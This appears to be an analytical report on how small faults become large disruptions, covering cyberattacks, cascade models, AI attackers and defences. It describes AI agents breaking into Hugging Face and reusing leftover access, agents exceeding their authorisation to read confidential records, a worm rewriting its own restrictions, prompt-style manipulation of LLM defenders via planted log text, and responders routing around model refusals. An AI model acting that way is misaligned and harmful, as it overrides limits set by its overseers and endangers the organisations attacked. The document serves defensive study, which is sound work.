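The attackers in these simulations have a complete map of the network and remove nodes according to a fixed rule. A real agent would start without a map but could learn from each result. The simulations don't test such an agent, so the following possibilities are inferences from the models and from what agents have done in other settings.

An agent could look for the critical component, whereas an accident would hit it only by chance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face listed about 54 clusters and systems within reach, but such a list doesn't show which machines the others depend on. On the western US grid, the critical nodes were those with the heaviest loads, and an agent would need internal traffic figures or diagrams to find the equivalent machines in a company. With the traffic figures, it could also wait for the busiest hour. At 70% load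 it would have to stop two of the five servers, but on Monday morning, at 85%, one would be enough.

Striking several components at once would defeat defences that rely on accidents being independent. If each of the five servers has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, two or more will fail on the same day only about once in a thousand days. An intruder whose stolen password opens all five can stop two in the same minute. Multiple starting points also help cascades spread in the threshold models. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* notes that with enough of them, large cascades occur whatever the threshold, though it deals with persuasion rather than machines. But preparing several strikes also gives defenders more chances to discover the attack. If an attacker needs five footholds and defenders have an independent 10% chance of finding each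 one beforehand, all five stay hidden only 59% of the time.

An attacker could also act again during recovery, when a system may be at its weakest. After a complete outage at 70% load, the first server to restart would face three and a half times the work it can handle, and would crash again. The operators have to keep visitors out until four servers are running, and an intruder who still has access could then bring the site down by stopping one of them. The Motter and Lai model and the Watts model can't represent this, because failed nodes never come back in either. At OpenAI, agents regained access to the company's infrastructure by using material that earlier agents had left behind, so access can survive a first clean-up. But those agents weren't trying to prolong an outage.

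Many attackers would have little reason to cause a failure that spreads. A criminal who wants a ransom gains nothing from shutting down organisations connected to the victim, and a wide outage could cut an AI agent off from the model it runs on.

### Conditions for a cascade

A local failure is most likely to become a large disruption when five conditions hold together:

- There is a shared dependency, which can also be a common pool of capacity.
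- There is little spare capacity. The systems that take over the work are already close to their limits. The margin at the busiest hour matters more than the average.
- Propagation is automatic. Traffic, orders or faulty instructions reach the next system without a person's decision, and faster than anyone could step in.
- There is no isolation. Nobody can disconnect the affected part or refuse the excess load in time. Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately shutting down lightly loaded nodes after the first failure can drastically reduce a cascade, because those nodes generate traffic but carry little for others.
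- Recovery is slow. The outage lasts longer than the reserves of the people who depend on the service, such as the stock on the clinics' shelves.

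## Large disruptions that began with small faults

The cascade models leave out the owners of real systems, who often respond to trouble by switching off more of the system. Such shutdowns caused much of the disruption in several of the best-known cases of the past decade, so testing the five conditions for a cascade requires looking at what people did as well as how the machines failed.

### Two worms in 2017

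WannaCry, a worm that made files unreadable and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The NHS, Britain's public health service, suffered badly although it was not the specific target.

The first fault was a missing update. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack* notes that every infected NHS organisation had Windows computers that lacked the available patches or were too old for Microsoft to support. Microsoft had issued the fix for Windows 7 in March. The Department of Health had been warned about cyberattacks on the NHS a year before the attack.

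WannaCry disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and also infected 603 GP practices and other organisations, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds*. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, while *NHS cyber attack*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an estimated total of more than 19,000.

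WannaCry locked staff out of computers at only 37 of the 81 disrupted trusts. The other 44 lost services even though the worm had locked none of their computers, though the infected trusts probably lost more. Some of the 44 shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time, and went back to pen and paper. That evening a security researcher activated a kill-switch that stopped WannaCry from locking further machines, so nobody knows how large the attack would have become.

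NotPetya followed six weeks later. It began at a small Ukrainian software company, where attackers tampered with an update to an accounting program that many firms used for their taxes. Inside each firm's network, the malware spread through the same Windows flaw that WannaCry used. It also stole credentials from infected machines and used them to enter patched machines. As in JadePuffer's first attack, victims could not recover their files by paying.

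The shipping company Maersk put its loss at $250–300 million in its annual report. US officials estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff handled about 80% of the normal volume by hand. Without that manual work, far more cargo would have been stuck in ports whose own computers were not infected.

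### Outages that the owners ordered

In late April 2021, criminals used the password to an old remote-access account to break into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The account didn't require a second proof of identity. On 7 May, their ransomware hit the company's office computers. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. and that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. They shut it down to keep the attack from reaching the equipment that controls the flow of fuel.

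The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and drivers who feared a shortage emptied many filling stations by buying early. Colonial's decision to shut the pipeline, rather than the malware itself, interrupted the fuel supply. That decision may still have been right, since the staff couldn't know at 6 a.m. how far the intruders had got. The US pipeline regulator alleged that Colonial had not planned properly for restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this contributed to the national effects.

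The effects of the attack and the shutdown are harder to separate at Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American insurers and a large share of the country's hospitals, pharmacies and doctors. Andrew Witty, then head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals used a stolen credential on 12 February 2024 to enter through a remote-access portal that lacked a second login check. Nine days later they encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres from outside networks.

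Witty said the malware did not spread to the rest of the group. But thousands of healthcare providers could no longer bill for their work. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of responding hospitals reported financial harm, although the criminals had not entered their networks. UnitedHealth put its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. Some of the harm to hospitals would have occurred even without the disconnection, because the criminals had already made many of the systems unusable.

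Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems when it discovered an attack at the start of September 2025. It also paused production, as The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK* (2025) mentions, and did not restart for about five weeks. The company has not published how the attackers got in, so the first fault may not have been small. Its accounts for the quarter to September show £196 million in exceptional costs from the incident. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected over 5,000 organisations. Many of these were suppliers whose computers still worked but whose main customer had stopped ordering parts.

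### Large outages with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. One part of its software expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20, and the mismatch made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* cites a US Congressional Research Service finding that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world because so many of them relied on the same supplier.

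Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that could no longer start, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and told investors it had lost $380 million in revenue. The same update did much less damage at other large US airlines, which recovered sooner. Delta and CrowdStrike blame each other for the difference.

On 13 November 2026, a contractor was replacing an old copper line at a remote Arkansas site of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The work appeared to set off problems at a second site, in Texas. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and the problems spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports.

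The FAA then halted departures across the country for nearly five hours. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds had kept working and that the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. So the halt was again a precaution by the owner of a partly working system. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, and two days later they still had not determined the root cause.

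The table sets these cases against the five conditions. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Shared dependency | Little spare capacity | Automatic spread | No timely isolation | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Unpatched Windows | In places | Yes | Yes, until the kill-switch | Days |
| NotPetya | Accounting program, then Windows | Partly, since staff could work by hand | Yes | Yes | About ten days at Maersk |
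| Colonial Pipeline | The pipeline | Yes | No | No, staff acted within about an hour | Five days |
| Change Healthcare | Payment system | Yes | Not beyond Change's own systems | No, but only after encryption | Weeks to months |
| CrowdStrike | Security software | Varied by company | Yes | Yes | Hours to days |
| Jaguar Land Rover | The carmaker's orders | Unclear | No sign of it | No | About five weeks |
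| FAA | Control network | Yes, in older equipment | Yes | Yes, at first | Five hours, then days of delays |

In every case, many people relied on the same system, and it took longer to recover than they could easily wait. Automatic spread is less common than the models suggest. Colonial, Change and Jaguar Land Rover isolated their systems, and the isolation itself disrupted the people who relied on them, because nobody else could do the work of the disconnected systems. Disconnecting a system therefore prevents a wider disruption only if its users can manage without it for a while.

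### Wide access without wide disruption

An attacker can enter hundreds of networks without causing a large disruption. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's security researchers, traces the break-ins to login pages exposed to the internet, weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. The researchers did not see the attacker exploit flaws in the devices themselves.

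The attackers had limited skills and relied on at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case they gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to get further into it. The stolen firewall settings contained passwords and network maps, and at several organisations the attackers then stole the complete database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as a ransomware gang would before encrypting data.

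Beyond that, the attackers mostly failed. Their notes, left on an open server, record patched targets, closed connections and exploits that didn't fit the system. AWS found that they couldn't fix a failed exploit or improvise when a plan stopped matching the network, and moved on to easier victims instead. Amazon sells security services, but the attackers' record of their failures is unusually good evidence because they wrote it for themselves.

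The campaign most obviously lacked real-time adaptation. The people running it followed plans that a model had written and didn't understand them well enough to fix them. Given what later models did on Zero Energy, a self-directed agent might have got further in some of these networks, so the campaign's failures are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

The attackers' skill wasn't the only limit on the disruption. At the organisations where they took every credential, they probably had enough access to stop work for days, but AWS reports no ransomware or other shutdown. Most of the victims also had little to do with one another, so even 600 outages would have stayed local. The worrying exceptions are clusters of devices that seemed to belong to managed service providers, companies that run networks for many clients, because an outage at one provider could have affected many of its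 clients.

The hackers who attacked refrigeration in France meant to cause damage, but the failures they caused could not spread from one site to another. In October 2026 they turned up the temperature overnight at about 700 sites, from supermarkets to butcher's shops, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out, and one supermarket owner guessed that the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros, as The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* reports. The controllers were a shared weakness, and the total damage was large because the attackers reached many sites directly. When a later attack hit a French blood bank, staff had enough time and spare cold storage to move the blood.

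Victims can also miss unauthorised access when it has little visible effect. Business Standard describes cases in India where AI agents exceeded their authorisation during tests and read confidential business records. The organisations learned of this only when the AI providers disclosed it. At Hugging Face, too, the agents did far less damage than their access allowed.

### Has a self-directed agent caused a large disruption?

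As of early December 2026, no published investigation shows that a self-directed agent caused a large disruption. Two attacks on public institutions that autumn come closest.

The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and took several applications offline as a precaution. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico identified it as the AI hacking kit ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). The disruption was a nuisance for staff but not a large one. It lasted around ten days and mainly affected internal tools. Officials couldn't see their salary information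 or request leave, while Outlook reportedly kept working, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*.

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, affected many more people. The department took online services down on 26 November. About 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit, its main benefit. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the benefit's online platform came back on 2 December, though new claimants still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person. Meanwhile, the department kept making about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth about £1.3 billion. Millions of people lost a convenient way to manage their benefits, but the disruption would unquestionably have been large if those payments had stopped.

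Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" pointed to AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. But speed alone doesn't show that a model chose the steps. The government has not identified the tools, and its assessment isn't a completed forensic finding, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions. Burnham also said that the DWP took services offline under a rehearsed plan. Even if investigators find that an AI agent was behind the intrusion, they will have to determine how much of the outage it caused and how much resulted from the planned shutdown.

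France blames the refrigeration attacks on Iranian military hackers. Its published evidence is the servers they used, similarities to earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. The hackers may have had help from AI, but none of this evidence suggests that an AI agent chose the steps. *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (Business Standard, 2026) also gives no indication that an agent chose the steps in the attacks on the medical technology company Stryker, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

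After a run of outages in mid-November 2026, Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the events were "not a coincidence", but US officials found no evidence of attacks or of a link between the outages. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a network change that exposed an older defect, and that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The head of the FAA said that investigators had found nothing related to AI behind the halt in flights (Iseminger, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*).

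AI may also have contributed to some outages indirectly, by finding flaws that defenders then rushed to fix. In October researchers' AI systems helped find the serious flaws in PHP. To prevent attacks, organisations hurried to install fixes or took vulnerable websites offline until they could. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that hurried patches for flaws found by AI also caused the November problems at banks and at the US National Security Agency. The agency cited scheduled maintenance, so that part of the argument is doubtful. The October shutdowns are better documented.

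There may be no confirmed case partly because victims disclose so little. The Commission said nothing publicly for four weeks, until Politico reported the attack. Investigators may also be unable to tell from logs whether a model or a person chose a command. Smaller disruptions have probably happened already, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says some recent incidents involving agentic attack tools caused downtime. The NCSC has not yet seen AI-powered malware feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure, but it considers this highly likely by 2028.

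### WannaCry and Change Healthcare with an agent

An adaptive worm would have had more ways into each hospital than WannaCry did, including into computers that had the March patch. WannaCry also had a kill switch. It checked for a particular web address and stopped if the address existed, so registering the address halted it. An adaptive worm might have removed that check, as the worm in the Toronto experiment sometimes rewrote restrictions in its own program.

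But the agent would have spread much more slowly. WannaCry reached machines around the world within hours, while the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small test network. At that pace, a worm released on 12 May 2017 might have infected a handful of hospital computers before staff started unplugging machines. An agent also would not have changed what happened in a hospital with locked computers and no good way to work without them.

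An AI agent could not have improved on the first step of the Change Healthcare attack, because the criminals simply logged in. It might have shortened the nine days between the first login and the encryption. If it had needed 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did on Zero Energy, the defenders would have had about 93% less time to respond. That might have made no difference, since they didn't stop the attack in nine days. The damage came mainly from Change's place in the payment system and the months it took to rebuild, neither of which depended on whether a person or an agent carried out the attack.

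AI agents could have let the attacker hit more targets. Providers that lost access to Change Healthcare could move some of their claims to competing services. An attacker with enough agents might have hit several of those competitors in the same week, leaving providers with nowhere to send their claims, though nobody has shown that agents can do this.

### The small faults that stayed small

The historical disruptions are famous because they grew, so we can't use them to work out how often small faults grow. Suppose ten faults a year turn into large disruptions, and all ten involve a shared dependency and a slow recovery. The chance that a fault with those two features grows is one in ten if there are 100 such faults a year, but one in 10,000 if there are 100,000. The ten large disruptions would look the same in both cases.

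Official statistics give only a rough idea of how often cyberattacks cause large disruptions. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). That is 4.4% of reports, but the share of all attacks is probably lower, because organisations are more likely to report attacks that have already done damage. In the same year the NCSC warned 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. If all of those were real and separate, the 80 would be equivalent to only 0.9% of them. A nationally significant attack also doesn't necessarily stop a service.

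In the FAA case, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the contractor had done the same kind of maintenance thousands of times without such problems. That suggests a very low risk per job, but the earlier jobs may not be comparable because the equipment at the Texas site had been in place for only about three weeks.

The FortiGate campaign involved more than 600 break-ins, with no large disruption on record. If these were 600 independent trials, they would put the chance of a large disruption below about 0.5% per break-in, with 95% confidence. But they were hardly independent, because one small group carried out all of them and tended to leave when it met resistance. The figure also can't be applied to an attacker like the one in France, who wanted to cause damage.

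## What stops an adaptive attack from growing

Many small faults stay small because something interrupts the events that would have made them large. A patch may remove the intruder's foothold, a limited account may keep the intruder from reaching other systems, or a clinic may have enough stock to last until the repair. These defences differ in how much the defender must know about the attacker beforehand, which matters against an agent that can change its method mid-attack.

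### Where each defence breaks the chain

| Defence | What it interrupts | Does it depend on knowing the attacker's method? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed weaknesses | Getting a foothold | Yes for patches, no for switching off unused systems |
| Limited permissions | Privilege escalation and lateral movement | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Later use of stolen passwords and keys | No |
| Segmentation | Spread to other machines | No, as long as the barrier itself holds |
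| Detection that triggers action | Any step before the goal | Yes for signatures, much less for decoys |
| Spare capacity | The cascade | No |
| Rehearsed recovery | A long outage | Mostly no |

A patch closes a flaw somebody has already found. Switching off the old supplier server instead would also remove the flaws nobody has found yet, so it would protect the wholesaler against zero-days on that server too.

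Limiting an account's permissions works however the intruder got in. The backup account only needs to copy certain files. If it could do nothing else, the agent could not use its password to get into the order system, whether it had found the password in a script, guessed it or bought it.

Short-lived credentials offer limited protection during a fast attack. A credential stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is six months for a password changed once a year and 30 minutes for a key that expires after an hour. Half an hour is plenty of time for an agent like JadePuffer's, which repaired a failed login in 31 seconds. An intruder who still controls the machine can also take the next key when it arrives. Short lifetimes mainly help by making old leaks worthless and by preventing an intruder who returns after a clean-up from using saved keys. They would probably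 have protected the Hugging Face accounts whose credentials OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset.

Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. This reduces a worm's contacts, but halving them stopped the hypothetical worm only when it had one attempt per machine. An agent can also attack the firewalls that separate the segments, since they have their own flaws and passwords.

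Of all detection methods, signatures depend most on how the attacker works. Decoys depend on this much less. No employee has a reason to use a fake password, so any use of it is suspicious, however the intruder found it. An agent that finds ten passwords, three of them decoys, and tries four at random will use at least one decoy 83% of the time. Rob Lee of the security training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack, recommends using decoys liberally because agents can't easily tell them from real systems. The early probing at Hugging Face produced only weak signals, none strong enough for the company's staff to investigate. Even a reliable decoy helps only if a person or program acts on the alarm.

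Spare capacity and substitutes stop the damage from reaching other people, but they don't stop the intruder. They work equally well when the cause is an accident, such as a digger cutting a power cable.

Recovery can also work without a full understanding of the attack. According to SANS, Hugging Face's team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because the agents had left behind test code that the responders couldn't tell apart from real hidden malware. But a firm still has to know roughly when the intrusion began, or it may restore a backup that already contains the intruder's changes. The security company Forescout recommends that firms running agents rehearse a fixed sequence for an agent that goes wrong: stopping it, revoking its credentials, isolating the affected systems and preserving the evidence.

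Defences that don't depend on the attacker's method should hold up better against adaptation, because switching techniques doesn't get round them. An adaptive attacker can still look for anywhere the owner forgot to apply them, which is a reason to have more than one layer.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose the wholesaler has three layers: limited permissions, segmentation, and an alarm that automatically isolates a server. Each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together against only 0.1% of attacks:

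0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that one administrator password controls all three layers, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting it. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is 5.1%, about 51 times as high. When layers share a cause of failure, removing that cause lowers the probability far more than adding layers does. A fourth layer under the same password would lower it only to 5.01%, while halving the chance that the attacker gets the password would lower it to 2.6%.

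The 5% figure is more realistic for an accident than for an intelligent attacker. An agent that meets three barriers has reason to look for a system that controls all of them. Monitoring and management systems are obvious candidates because they usually have access to everything else.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

This happened in an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Practice networks usually have nobody defending them. The researchers added AI agents that secured the network, watched for intrusions and responded while another agent attacked. In every defended test, the attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller one that a company can run on its own machines.

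On two networks from an open research platform, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove it has reached a machine. The researchers tried one defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with control of all the machines. They then used two commercial scenarios that were closer to real organisations, in which the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to work out the network for itself.

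| Network | Defence | What the attacker took |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | Defender on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | Defenders covering all machines | None |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | Defender on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | Defenders covering all machines | None |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min |
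| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | None in 4 h 39 min |

A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker went through another machine with the same weakness. Defending every machine was completely effective, and a single central defender could do this for as little as $1.31 in model fees.

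In the company scenario, the Claude defender changed the passwords of all the company's user accounts but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a record of the defender's commands, including a new administrator password. The unprotected logs thus defeated two seemingly separate layers of defense, monitoring and password changes. The defender still tripled the time the attack took, which would have given a human team most of a working day to step in.

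The paper's headline result, that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%, is too favourable. The upper figure comes from the company scenario, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the tests with a defender on one machine, in which the attacker still took at least two-thirds of what it took unopposed. It also leaves out alias2-mini's failure in the company scenario. That model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude, but it changed no passwords and later locked itself out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute much of the failure to instructions written for Claude. They may be right, but most of them work at Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini.

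The success in the two-organisation scenario also needs qualification. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing. Existing strong passwords and login limits kept the attacker out. The undefended attacks took about 48 hours over several sessions, and one that lasted 4 hours 10 minutes reached only three machines. A result of zero after less than five hours is therefore weaker evidence than it appears in the table, although the researchers ended both defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress.

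Most of the defended results come from single runs, and the attacker was noisy even though its instructions called for stealth. The researchers think this noise made detection look easier than it would be against a stealthier intruder. When the defenders fully protected the 30-machine network, their firewall rules also made every server unreachable. The scoring counted flags and captured machines but did not measure whether legitimate users could still work.

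### Testing defences against a replayed attack

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) did check whether a defence left the network working. They ran a scripted attack on an emulated company network, had AI agents propose and install a defence, and ran exactly the same attack again, so the attack did not adapt to the defence. A defence succeeded if the attack completed a smaller share of its steps and the compromised machine could still reach another machine on the local network and a page on the internet.

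The researchers ran four attacks, including ransomware and data theft, on networks of three sizes. They compared one agent that did everything with a team in which separate agents proposed and installed the defence. In the full version, a critic also reviewed the work and sent it back for correction. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

| Set-up | Attempts | Success rate | Average cost | Average time |
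|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 600 | 10.7% | $0.09 | 60 seconds |
| Team without the critic's feedback | 599 | 38.6% | $0.22 | 96 seconds |
| Team with the critic's feedback | 583 | 46.7% | $0.47 | 124 seconds |

Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.57 for each successful defence without the critic's feedback and $1.01 with it. The feedback is therefore worth paying for only if failed attempts add a further cost, such as an engineer's time to review each one.

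Restrictions on the machines themselves, such as removing permissions, succeeded in 63.3% of 341 attempts, compared with 5.8% of 139 attempts to filter traffic at network devices. The filtering rules often looked correct but were in the wrong place, or came after another rule that had already let the traffic through. A firm therefore shouldn't count a network barrier as a layer of defence until somebody has tested it. The study had no human experts for comparison, and its results aren't evidence that segmentation fails when engineers do it well.

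Several defences together reduced the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, and the benefit levelled off by the fourth defence. Blocking one step counts as a success for the defence even if the attack can still reach its goal, so the success rates are a poor measure of how many attacks would have failed altogether.

Frydman and colleagues excluded attackers that change their plans, which is the main limit on what the study shows about agents. Some defences failed even against a script because they disabled one program while others that could do the same job remained. An agent would look for such substitutes on purpose, so the 63.3% rate would probably be lower against an agent. The study also used only Linux endpoints, and its two connection tests can't show whether an accounts system still works.

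### When the response causes the outage

The critic's feedback made COHORT's defences more effective but also more disruptive. With the feedback, 12% of attempted defences failed a connection test, compared with 5.7% without it. The researchers could discard those attempts because they were working on a copy of a network. On a live network, automatic responses with the same error rate would themselves cause outages.

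Requiring a person to approve everything isn't a good solution either, since waiting for a manager made the wholesaler too slow to keep up with a fast agent. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits are built in* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel proposes that automatic systems act freely when an action has limited effects and is easy to undo, and have less authority as the consequences grow. He suggests that a firm might accept one or two wrong actions in a hundred for processes that can tolerate an interruption.

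A simple rule shows why the consequences matter so much. Let q be the chance that an alert is right, L the loss that isolating the machine would prevent, and c the cost of isolating it. Isolation is worthwhile on average if

q × L > c

If isolating a laptop costs $200 and could prevent a $50,000 loss, the wholesaler should do it whenever the alert has more than a 0.4% chance of being right. If isolating the order system costs $20,000 in lost business and could prevent the same loss, the chance has to be above 40%. An automatic system that used one threshold for both would either leave laptops exposed or stop deliveries too often.

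An attacker may also be able to raise q on purpose. In the earlier example, five servers run at 85% of capacity, and losing one brings down the website. If an automatic defender isolates any server that looks infected, an intruder could take the site down by making one healthy server look infected, without controlling any of the five. If the defender is a language model, an attacker might also influence its decisions by planting text in a log or a file. In ITWeb's *Cyber Insight urges businesses to test what happens*, the security company Cyber Insight argues that surrounding systems should limit what an AI responder can do, because instructions to the model may not be enough.

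There seems to be no documented case of an attacker provoking a large shutdown this way, but the danger is plausible enough to justify some simple limits. The website's owner could let the defender isolate one server at quiet times but require approval when the other servers have no room for its traffic. The drawback is that an intruder who really has taken over a server at a busy time would stay there until someone approved the isolation.

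### Responders whose tools refused to help

Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after the July attack. They first sent the logs to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face says those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

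The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The refusals affected the investigation, not the first detection, and Hugging Face did not estimate how much time it lost.

Refusals also interrupted the response to an attack on OpenCode, an open-source platform, in autumn 2026. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), relaying an Axios report, the attack lasted two days. Models helped at first, then refused when the responders uploaded code that might be malicious. The team had to get special access from OpenAI to continue.

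Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defenders need open models so they don't have to ask permission during an attack. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, sees no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. But *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also describes why the government is cautious. In June, the government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had bypassed one model's cyber safeguards. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Hugging Face said in its disclosure that its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

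A filter that looks only at the request can't solve this problem, because responders and attackers may submit the same code. Checking who is asking is more promising. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give verified security specialists fewer refusals. Diana Kelley of Noma Security therefore exaggerates when she says that no leading provider offers responders a verified route (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). But verified users complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

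Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that these programmes also give AI companies a new power to help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Defenders who use an open model don't depend on those companies, but the model is equally available to attackers, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for the wholesaler to run. A small firm would have to rely on a security service that had arranged access or tested its own model before the attack.

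Safeguards on commercial models put defenders at the greatest disadvantage when attackers can get much the same help from an open model. They are easier to justify for abilities that open models don't yet have. GLM-5.2's results in AISI's tests suggest that these safeguards may give defenders months of extra time rather than years.

### Who gains more from AI?

Attackers can tolerate more failures than defenders can. OpenAI's agents failed in most of their recorded actions at Hugging Face and still got in, whereas a defender whose actions failed that often would bring down its own network. Attackers who run an open model also don't have to obey a provider's rules, and any attacker can choose a target that is behind on its updates. Adkins and colleagues think the balance already favoured attackers and that AI could tip it completely in their favour.

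But defenders have advantages that attackers lack. They know their own networks, they can study a program's source code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Seven teams in a US government contest used AI to find 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time, according to Adkins and colleagues, who imagine software suppliers finding and repairing flaws automatically before release and, later, networks repairing themselves without waiting for the supplier. But a customer who changes a supplier's software must worry whether the repair is correct and who is liable if it isn't.

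Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that better models improve attack and defence equally. They also cite an earlier contest between AI attackers and defenders that found no statistically significant difference between the two. That result could mean that the sides were evenly matched or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Both experiments also gave defenders a capable agent that was already in place with permission to act, which many firms don't have.

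Much of the dispute is about the difference between finding flaws and fixing them. The average number of known, unfixed flaws on a firm's systems equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time the firm takes to fix one. If ten relevant flaws become public each month and the wholesaler takes a month to install each fix, an average of ten are unfixed at any time. If AI doubles the rate, that number rises to twenty. The total number of disclosures did roughly double between January and August 2026. To keep the average at ten, the wholesaler would have to install each fix in half the time, even if defenders had found all the new flaws.

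In the long run, the same discoveries could leave fewer flaws for attackers to find, provided that new software doesn't add flaws as quickly as old ones are fixed. Until then, large software companies and firms with automatic updates may become safer while slower firms become more exposed. The wholesaler could join the safer group without any AI of its own by turning on automatic updates and switching off its unused server.
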